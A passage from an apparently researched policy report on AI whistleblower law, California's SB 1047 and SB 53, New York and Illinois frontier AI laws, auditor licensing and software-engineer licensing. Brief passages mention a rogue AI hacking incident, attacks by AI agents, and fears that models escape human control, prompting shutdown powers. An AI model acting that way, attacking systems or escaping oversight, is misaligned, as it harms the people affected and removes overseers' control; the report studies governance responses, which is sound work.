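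The California law's remedies are weaker than the federal bill's. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages and predicts that its many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive. The burden of proof does help employees. Under a rule already in the April draft, an employee must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

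Such a rule matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. SB 53 would probably not have helped her even with a favourable burden of proof, because harm to children from a consumer product is unlikely to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

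There is no official count yet of how many people have reported dangers under SB 53. The state is due to publish anonymised summaries of employee reports from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025).

### The federal bill

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The bill covers far more people, since it does not limit protection to risk specialists or employees of large developers. It also sets no casualty threshold. A worker need only reasonably believe that the employer has broken a federal law, left a security gap or failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger.

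A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but the worker may have less time to act than that, because the complaint must be filed first and the aviation-safety procedure that the bill borrows for complaints normally sets a 90-day deadline.

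No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into arbitration before she sought relief. An agreement like OpenAI's would therefore be unenforceable against someone who had reported a danger to Congress. But the bill doesn't penalise a company for writing such an agreement, and a worker who doesn't know her rights may obey it anyway. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes closing this gap with a ban modelled on the SEC's rule. AIWI would also protect public disclosure when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The 2024 signatories asked companies to accept something similar.

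In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure, because it had support in both parties and no substantial opposition from industry. By November 2026 it had not passed. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-November it was also uncertain whether that bill would pass, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

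Whistleblower protections could also pass as part of the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026. The draft has been split into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It would also displace state laws on AI development for three years. If those included SB 53's safety duties, California staff would lose the right to report breaches of them, and how well they were protected overall would depend on the breadth of the federal protections.

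### European protection

EU whistleblower law, like most American whistleblower law, protects people who report legal violations, but the EU imposes more duties on AI companies. A company that ignored a serious danger might break the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk, and a worker could report the breach under the Whistleblower Directive of 2019. The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, such as when the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

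The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, but protection against dismissal comes from the national laws that implement the EU whistleblower directive. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act only since August 2026.

### An engineer who fears a lawful training run

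Suppose an engineer in San Francisco helps train models at a large frontier developer. Tests on a small model convince her that the next model will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Her managers intend to train it without improving security, and as far as she knows, no law forbids this.

California's general whistleblower law does not protect her, because she has no violation to report. SB 53 probably doesn't either, because she trains models and is not responsible for assessing or managing their risks. If she told a colleague on the safety team and he went to the Attorney General, he would be covered, provided he had reasonable cause to believe the danger met the catastrophic threshold. Tens of millions of dollars in damage, as in Bullock and Arnold's example, would fall far short of the $1 billion required, so he would have to show why the attacks might also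 injure more than 50 people.

She has stronger legal protection if the plan conflicts with the safety framework that SB 53 requires her company to publish. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces civil penalties, so she would be reporting a violation, and California's general law protects any employee who does that. A safety statute can therefore widen whistleblower protection without mentioning whistleblowers, because each new duty gives staff another kind of violation they can lawfully report.

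The federal bill would cover her whatever her job title, if she reported to her manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. She would need evidence, such as her test results, of a particular danger. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative harms would remain unprotected. That would exclude one of the main fears in the 2024 letter, a general worry that more capable models may escape human control.

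She might be better protected in Europe. British law covers warnings about dangers to health and safety even if no law has been broken. In Paris, she could report a suspected failure to assess or reduce systemic risk if the AI Act applied to the model. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her if she gave her results to a newspaper in San Francisco, even if her managers had ignored every earlier warning.

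### How much the letter influenced the laws

Sen. Chuck Grassley cites restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for his bill, complaining in his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that they discourage AI workers from making disclosures to the federal government. Bullock and Arnold also trace the bill to the controversy over those agreements. They say the controversy helped convince employees, commentators and lawmakers that existing law was inadequate.

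The signatories also had a more direct link to Congress. William Saunders, one of the seven who signed the letter by name, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. The subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, co-sponsored Grassley's bill the following May. The bill also protects reports of dangers that break no law, the gap the signatories had identified. This is good evidence that practitioners helped put the problem on the agenda, but weaker evidence that they shaped the bill's wording, since "substantial and specific danger" comes from the existing law for civil servants. Coons also had his own reasons. Sen. Coons's office (2025) linked the bill to his earlier work on making technology companies share information about their products' dangers.

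In California, the organisations sponsoring SB 53 told legislators that AI researchers would probably be the first to know of a serious risk but that company contracts might prevent them from reporting it. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes the protections as a response to concerns raised by staff at companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. However, Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, already had whistleblower provisions when the state Senate passed it in May 2024, two weeks before the letter. The letter therefore did not introduce the idea in California, though it may have strengthened the case for it.

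Both SB 53 and the federal bill protect practitioners who report concerns to officials or managers, but otherwise leave non-disparagement clauses intact. Neither gives practitioners the freedom to criticise their employers in public, which was central to the letter.

### DeepMind's lifelong clause

Two years after the letter, researchers at Google DeepMind in London were still working under a clause like the one OpenAI had abandoned. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC on 21 October 2026 that she had resigned because Google was doing more work for the US and Israeli militaries. She added that her contract in principle barred her from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over military work, posted the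 clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it made no exception for legally protected disclosures.

Current staff checked their contracts after Liguori's interview, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel. They were concerned about more than military contracts. One employee, quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, argued that the public often learns about AI's harms only when insiders speak out.

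On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. Four days later a spokesperson said that Google had removed the post-employment restriction from new hires' contracts. Like OpenAI, Google made concessions soon after departing employees attracted press attention. But new hires still cannot disparage the company while they work there. Existing staff's contracts have not changed, so they rely on Google's voluntary promise not to enforce the clause after they leave.

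British law gives them some protection by voiding any contract term to the extent that it bars a protected disclosure. This would cover a researcher who reasonably believed that a model endangered people's health or safety and reported it through the proper channels. It might not cover Liguori's objections to military work, unless they revealed a crime or another failure that the law lists. Kirsch says that he raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed until the dispute became public.

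If a clause is only partly void, workers also have to judge for themselves which criticisms are safe. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban but thought it would still intimidate people. Staff want Google to delete the ban from existing contracts, which would give them legal certainty. Google did not say in its statement whether it would do so.

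## Lab employees and the state frontier AI laws

By September 2024, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier AI, and only needed Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. This gave employees of the leading AI developers an unusually clear chance to help win a binding safety law. They could support specific duties and penalties instead of asking for regulation in general, and several of their employers had taken positions on the bill. Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

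### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Scott Wiener wrote before SB 53, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to costly modifications of such models. It was intended to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

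Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and add appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and evaluation.

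The bill required a developer to take reasonable care, a standard familiar from negligence law, rather than to guarantee that its model was harmless. A court would have considered how the company's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, whether the company followed it, and how rigorously it investigated risks.

The bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the computing thresholds, and its members could have had no financial interest in the companies they regulated. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

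The Attorney General could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. Because the fine rose with the cost of training, it would have kept its deterrent effect as models grew.

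### Employees against their employers

On 9 September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. The signatories warned that the most powerful models might soon widen access to biological weapons and enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

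The employees' expertise counted most when they said developers could comply, because opponents were telling Newsom the opposite, and people who tested models for a living were well placed to contradict them.

Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a San Francisco Standard count of 37 signatories who worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Just under a third of the signatories were contradicting their current employer. They were a small part of those companies' workforces, so the statement is poor evidence of what most staff thought.

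OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation, although Sam Altman had earlier asked Congress for regulation. In August 2024 two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised the company for resisting duties that it claimed to have accepted voluntarily. They took its opposition as a reason to doubt those promises. Their criticism was fair, because a state's power to punish lapses is what makes a rule binding rather than voluntary, though a company might reasonably accept a practice and still object to that power.

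Employees of Anthropic and xAI risked less by signing. Musk and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Joseph Gordon-Levitt sign letter* (2024). Anthropic first asked for changes, and after legislators amended the bill in August, the company concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks.

Anthropic influenced the bill's wording, but the 120 employees spoke out too late to do so. Legislators removed provisions from earlier versions that would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers and exposed company officers to perjury charges. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. When the employees published their statement, the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision.

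### A divided field

AI researchers outside the companies also disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, as did Hinton. A group of academics including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig admitted that it did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward". Its opponents included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's main AI research team; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection had helped start the boom in machine learning.

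Li's main concern was the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. She argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for misuse they could not foresee, and that companies would respond by releasing fewer of the models universities depend on. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta, made a similar case in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, calling the requirements technically infeasible and predicting that they would reduce access to advanced AI for academics and startups.

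Universities and startups would rarely have had to comply, since few could spend $100 million on a training run. They could still have been affected indirectly, because a cautious company might have stopped publishing its best models. A developer would have had to take reasonable care that many modified copies of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk, which is difficult once anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a model on a stranger's computer.

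Business groups exaggerated the burden of SB 1047. California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability", although the final text required reasonable care, not guarantees. Some Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also wanted a veto. A 19 August letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but found substantial problems in its basic design. Opponents in Congress also pointed to their own work on AI legislation, which has not yet produced a comparable federal law.

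### The veto and the expert group

Newsom rejected the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention the employees' statement. In it, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and called for "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors, but he objected to regulating models by size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, while a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic tasks. The law could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules informed by an empirical study of how AI was developing.

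Newsom then asked Li to co-lead a group of experts with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Because AI researchers disagreed about SB 1047, he could reject the bill and still take expert advice. Belfield had expected a divided profession to be weak in this way.

According to EIN Presswire's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, the group published a draft in March 2025 and revised it after public comment. The final report appeared in June. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, reports that the group agreed with Newsom that size should not be the only criterion. But it also went beyond the opponents' case: it considered outside evaluation important because developers do not always volunteer information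 about their safety practices and tests.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The table compares its main provisions with those of the vetoed bill.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
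| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Must describe the company's own approach to catastrophic risk, and the company must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No limit on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
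| Oversight | A new board approves updated thresholds | An existing department advises the legislature on thresholds |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | No duty |
| Largest fines | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

Both texts also include whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The later text omits almost every provision that would have let an outsider overrule a company's judgement about its own model.

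SB 53 makes some company promises enforceable, because a large developer must follow its published framework. The framework has to cover a list of subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and protects its models from theft, but the law sets no minimum standard for the contents. A company that finds its framework too strict can lower the standard, provided it still covers every required subject and publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

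The fine is also small for these companies. Even the smallest developer with the full set of duties, at $500 million in yearly revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for a violation. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a fine that small would change a company's choice only if racing and restraint were already almost equally attractive. The law may still deter companies through publicity or through court cases over false statements.

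Some of this weakness was in the original bill, and the legislature added the rest. A September 2025 analysis by the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer and limited some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm.

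SB 53's threshold makes Newsom's explanation of his veto less convincing. The law uses the same 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 and exempts companies with lower revenue from most duties, so it largely leaves out small companies with dangerous specialised models, as SB 1047 would have. He may have thought a crude threshold mattered less when the duties were light. If so, he objected to the weight of SB 1047's duties more than his veto message suggested.

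Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Some practitioners outside the companies also supported the bill, including Clark Barrett, co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, who praised it in a California State Senate press release. The committee's summary of the bill's supporters lists unions, civil society groups and AI safety organisations, but no group of lab employees like the one that had backed SB 1047.

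### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with public support from Hinton and Bengio. That version was closer to SB 1047 than the final law is, since it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing the bill that December. The final law omits the ban, resembles SB 53 in most respects, and limits fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it.

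As in California, prominent researchers supported a New York bill with strong duties, but the governor signed a law that mainly requires disclosure. In New York, this happened within a single year.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). In Illinois, the state's emergency agency and Attorney General receive the auditor's full report, and the public gets a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The audits and most other duties begin in 2028.

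The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. This should catch a developer that skips a test it promised, but would do little about one that never promised the test. An auditor under SB 1047, by contrast, would have checked compliance with a legal duty of care.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 throughout, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, and the bill passed the House 110 to 0. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection has some merit, because AI auditing is new and two competent auditors might disagree about whether a developer had followed a vaguely worded framework. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could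 do the audits.

Legislators kept the audits but made concessions on other points. Partly in response to Anthropic, they clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets. They also postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue under the law. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Nonprofit advocates supported the audit requirement, but lab employees have no documented role in the hearings or the drafting.

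### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI audits, neither of which requires developers to be audited. AB 1405 requires auditors who assess compliance with state law to register with the state. It bars them from examining their own earlier work and from taking jobs in which a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, which must show they have the expertise to assess AI risks.

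A developer's main incentive to hire an independent auditor is legal. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that if someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Careful developers might want that protection, but an audit could also give a plaintiff evidence, which careless developers might reasonably fear.

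In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues that industry cannot "grade its own homework". But companies in California may still assess themselves unless another law requires an audit. The two laws are better understood as preparation for an audit requirement, because a state needs qualified auditors before it can require audits.

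It is unclear how far AI companies supported either law, or whether their current staff helped with the drafting. The approach draws partly on a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, both then at OpenAI, that governments license private organisations to regulate AI developers. SB 813's state-approved auditors are a limited version of that idea.

### The return of the vetoed provisions

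The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 showed that California gave up broader incident reporting when it adopted SB 53 instead of SB 1047. SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident mainly if someone is hurt or a catastrophe occurs, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold that would cover attacks of this kind. SB 1047 would also have covered failures of a developer's controls and unrequested behaviour by a model, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under that bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours, although it could have argued that a break-in at one company did not increase the risk of mass casualties.

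The difference in penalties is larger. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation under its general business law. If SB 1047 had been in force and the state had proved that OpenAI broke it, the maximum penalty for a single violation would have been at least $10 million, because a covered model had to cost over $100 million. The state may still win more than $2,500 in the current suit, since it can allege many violations. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

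Even the laws' sponsors thought them insufficient. On 3 September, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California, including Wiener, called on the labs to negotiate a voluntary slowdown in development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not regard such an agreement as a substitute for legislation, but they doubted that governments could act quickly enough.

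Two weeks later Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to require outside evaluators and a means of emergency shutdown, two requirements he had vetoed in 2024. A four-member panel advised the agencies and included Hadfield, by then a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Newsom released the panel's recommendations on 18 November. They would make independent testing mandatory and let the state order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also cap recursive self-improvement. SB 1047 had no such cap and would not have let the state order a shutdown without going to court.

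Legislators cannot introduce bills on these proposals until 7 December. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert group and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company welcomed the attention to independent evaluation.

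### Employee pressure or company consent

For the period up to the summer of 2026, the evidence better supports the view that the laws enacted after the veto passed because the most powerful companies had obtained terms they could accept. The laws could also be a delayed result of the employees' campaign, which may have kept the idea of frontier regulation alive after the veto.

The 2024 signatories wanted companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. SB 1047 would have required both, but SB 53 requires a company only to describe its approach and do what it describes. Large developers were already publishing documents of this kind, so the law changed little for them. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported SB 315 less than two years later. By then it faced similar duties in two other states, and the third law added few new ones apart from the audits. Illinois lawmakers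 estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so similar state laws may suit a company better than fifty different ones.

Consent from the rest of the industry mattered less. Legislators passed SB 53 and the Illinois audit duty over the objections of trade associations that represent many technology companies. Each successful bill had support from at least one large developer, but SB 1047 failed despite Anthropic's qualified approval and Musk's support.

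Wiener and the advocacy groups did more than lab employees to sustain the campaign after the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) defended the new bill by matching its provisions to the expert group's recommendations, a shrewd approach because Newsom had commissioned them. The Illinois case is also evidence against a large role for employees. Illinois adopted a yearly audit requirement without a visible campaign by lab staff, while California had such a campaign in 2024 and still does not require audits. The comparison is imperfect because Illinois could copy laws that had already been fought over in California.

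Employees may also have influenced their companies privately, which would leave little evidence. OpenAI's managers knew in 2024 that some of their researchers publicly disagreed with them, which may have made it harder to oppose the next bill. Without an account from someone involved, it is impossible to tell how much this mattered compared with the lower cost of compliance.

Practitioners have a stronger claim to have influenced Newsom's change of mind in 2026. CalMatters attributes the change to public alarm, and mentions both the attacks by AI agents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that the technology could "kill all humans". The attacks probably mattered more, since Newsom's order dealt directly with reporting such incidents. But researchers had been predicting a loss of control for years, and the attacks made them more credible.

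In October 2026 Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs that hire them. The following month Newsom's panel recommended that California license auditors and consider having officials assign them to companies, so that developers could no longer choose their own auditors.

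## The professional bodies: ACM, IEEE and BCS

The Californian proposal to license AI auditors borrows from older professions, in which the state requires people to hold a licence before they practise. This requirement, called licensure, restricts employers as well as individuals, because a hospital cannot employ a doctor to treat patients if she has lost her licence. Computing has large professional bodies but almost no licensure.

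Four professional bodies are the most relevant to AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society of computer scientists based in New York. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers engineering more broadly, and its American arm, IEEE-USA, works on public policy. BCS, Britain's Chartered Institute for IT, has around 70,000 members. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society that runs one of the field's main conferences.

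A professional body can influence safety by controlling who enters the profession, disciplining members, writing technical standards that the law adopts, and lobbying.

| | Control of entry | Discipline | Technical standards | Policy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | None | Can expel members | Not a main activity | Policy committees in the US and Europe |
| IEEE | None, but helped create a US licence exam | Can expel members | Writes many, including those for Wi-Fi | IEEE-USA represents American members |
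| BCS | None, but awards Chartered status | Can expel members and strike them off its register | Leads a government consortium on checking AI systems | Campaigns for compulsory registration |
| AAAI | None | Can exclude people from membership and events | Not a main activity | Promotes AI research and its responsible use |

Professional bodies that do not control entry to the profession have little power to discipline their members. The ACM's code of ethics, last revised in 2018, tells members to report signs that a system might cause harm, and to consider whistleblowing if their leaders do not act. It also says that a system whose future risks cannot be reliably predicted must be reassessed frequently or should not be deployed. As written, this is stricter than California's SB 53, which sets no limit on release. But members may lose their jobs for following the code, and the only penalty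 they risk for ignoring it is the loss of a membership they do not need in order to work.

### Texas licenses software engineers

Texas has restricted the professional title "engineer" to licence holders since 1937. By the 1990s many programmers were calling themselves software engineers, and in June 1998 the state's Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a discipline in which it could issue licences. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, a sceptical paper, reports that the board expected this to improve education and the practice of software development. The board also wanted to help people who were already using the title.

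There was no suitable exam, so the board used an existing rule that let engineers get a licence without one if they had at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree. These applicants needed more endorsements from licensed engineers than others did and faced closer scrutiny. By May 2002 Texas had 44 licensed software engineers.

The board also asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define criteria for exams. The two societies had worked together since 1993 to establish software engineering as a profession, with its own code of ethics and an agreed body of knowledge. The request from Texas divided them. In May 1999 the ACM's governing council declared licensing premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the joint committee because it thought helping Texas was becoming the committee's main purpose.

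John White, the ACM's chief executive, and Barbara Simons, a former president, defended the decision, arguing that a field does not need licensing to be a profession (White and Simons, 2002). They distinguished licensing from certification, in which a recognised authority vouches for someone's competence but the law does not require them to be certified. The ACM also feared that the public would take a licence as a guarantee that its holder could produce dependable software, when nobody yet knew enough to give such a guarantee.

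IEEE, by contrast, supported licensure. IEEE-USA and the IEEE Computer Society joined the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in a consortium that began promoting it in 2007. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the American licence exams, agreed to develop a software engineering exam after ten state boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Candidates first sat the exam in 2013.

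### An exam with 81 candidates

The exam attracted 81 candidates in its first five yearly sittings, and 19 registered for the sixth, according to NCEES. The council reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 its board decided to end the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

Exams in other small engineering disciplines attracted more candidates. In April 2017 the software exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 37 in agricultural and biological engineering, 55 in naval architecture and marine engineering, and 317 in chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). It also quotes Tim Miller, the council's director of exams, who said that few software graduates were taking even the preliminary exam in engineering fundamentals, and that it is hard to attract candidates if state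 boards do not regulate the profession.

An ACM task force had foreseen the second problem. Its chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reported in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company. Licensing laws mainly cover people who sell engineering services directly to the public or who approve designs that a state agency must review. Almost everyone who writes safety-critical software works for a company or the government, so almost none of them would have needed the licence. Even in established disciplines, only about 40 per cent of civil engineers and 10 per cent of electrical engineers were licensed in 2001.

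The ACM's opposition may have discouraged some candidates, but the exemption is enough to explain the exam's failure. The American experience is therefore weak evidence about what compulsory licensing would do. It does suggest that few AI researchers would seek an optional licence, because they can already choose among many employers.

### The case against licensing AI engineers

Knight and Leveson also argued that licensing would fail to protect the public even if the law required it. Examiners need a settled body of knowledge, and software engineering did not have one for safety-critical systems. An IEEE committee was trying to define what every software engineer should know, but it had left out the special skills these systems require. Legal challenges had pushed examiners into using only multiple-choice questions, which test judgement poorly. Updating an exam typically took three years,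 and licences in most states lasted for life.

These objections are stronger for frontier AI. An exam written when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would not have been due for its first revision until 2026. Researchers also still disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe.

Licensing would also keep out some capable people. Knight and Leveson pointed out that many competent software engineers had no computer science degree, and that a field short of workers would not accept an exam that excluded large numbers of them. Examiners would therefore set a low pass mark, which would do little for safety. A strict AI licence would also make licensed practitioners scarcer, which would increase their bargaining power over employers. Legislators might reasonably suspect practitioners of wanting a licence for that reason.

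The task force's last worry was that licensing would expose software engineers to malpractice lawsuits. American courts had refused to hear such claims against them, partly because theirs was not a licensed profession. Licensed engineers might need insurance, which in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year. Juries and insurers would gradually decide what counted as good engineering, and an engineer might have to choose between the practice that was safest in court and the one she thought was safest for users. But immunity from malpractice claims also removes a reason to be careful.

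The best reply to these arguments draws on construction, where many people may work on a building's design but only the engineer who approves it for submission to the state needs a licence. A legislature could similarly require a licensed person to approve each frontier training run or release, without requiring anyone else to have a licence. It would not have to decide which coders, testers and managers to license, and few people would be excluded from the field. An approver who could lose her licence for signing carelessly would have a personal reason to refuse, and her managers could not lawfully go ahead without a signature.

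They could still look for someone more willing to sign, so the law would have to protect an approver who refused, and perhaps let the state appoint her. This arrangement also doesn't settle what she should check, a difficulty that Californian auditors share. A licence can make someone answerable for using the knowledge the field has, but it cannot supply knowledge the field lacks.

The ACM task force listed government regulation first among its alternatives, ahead of independent inspection of software and pressure from insurers, so it did not oppose binding rules in general. Its members wanted regulators to look at the product and the industry that made it rather than the individual engineer, which is the approach SB 1047 took in 2024.

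### Britain's proposed register

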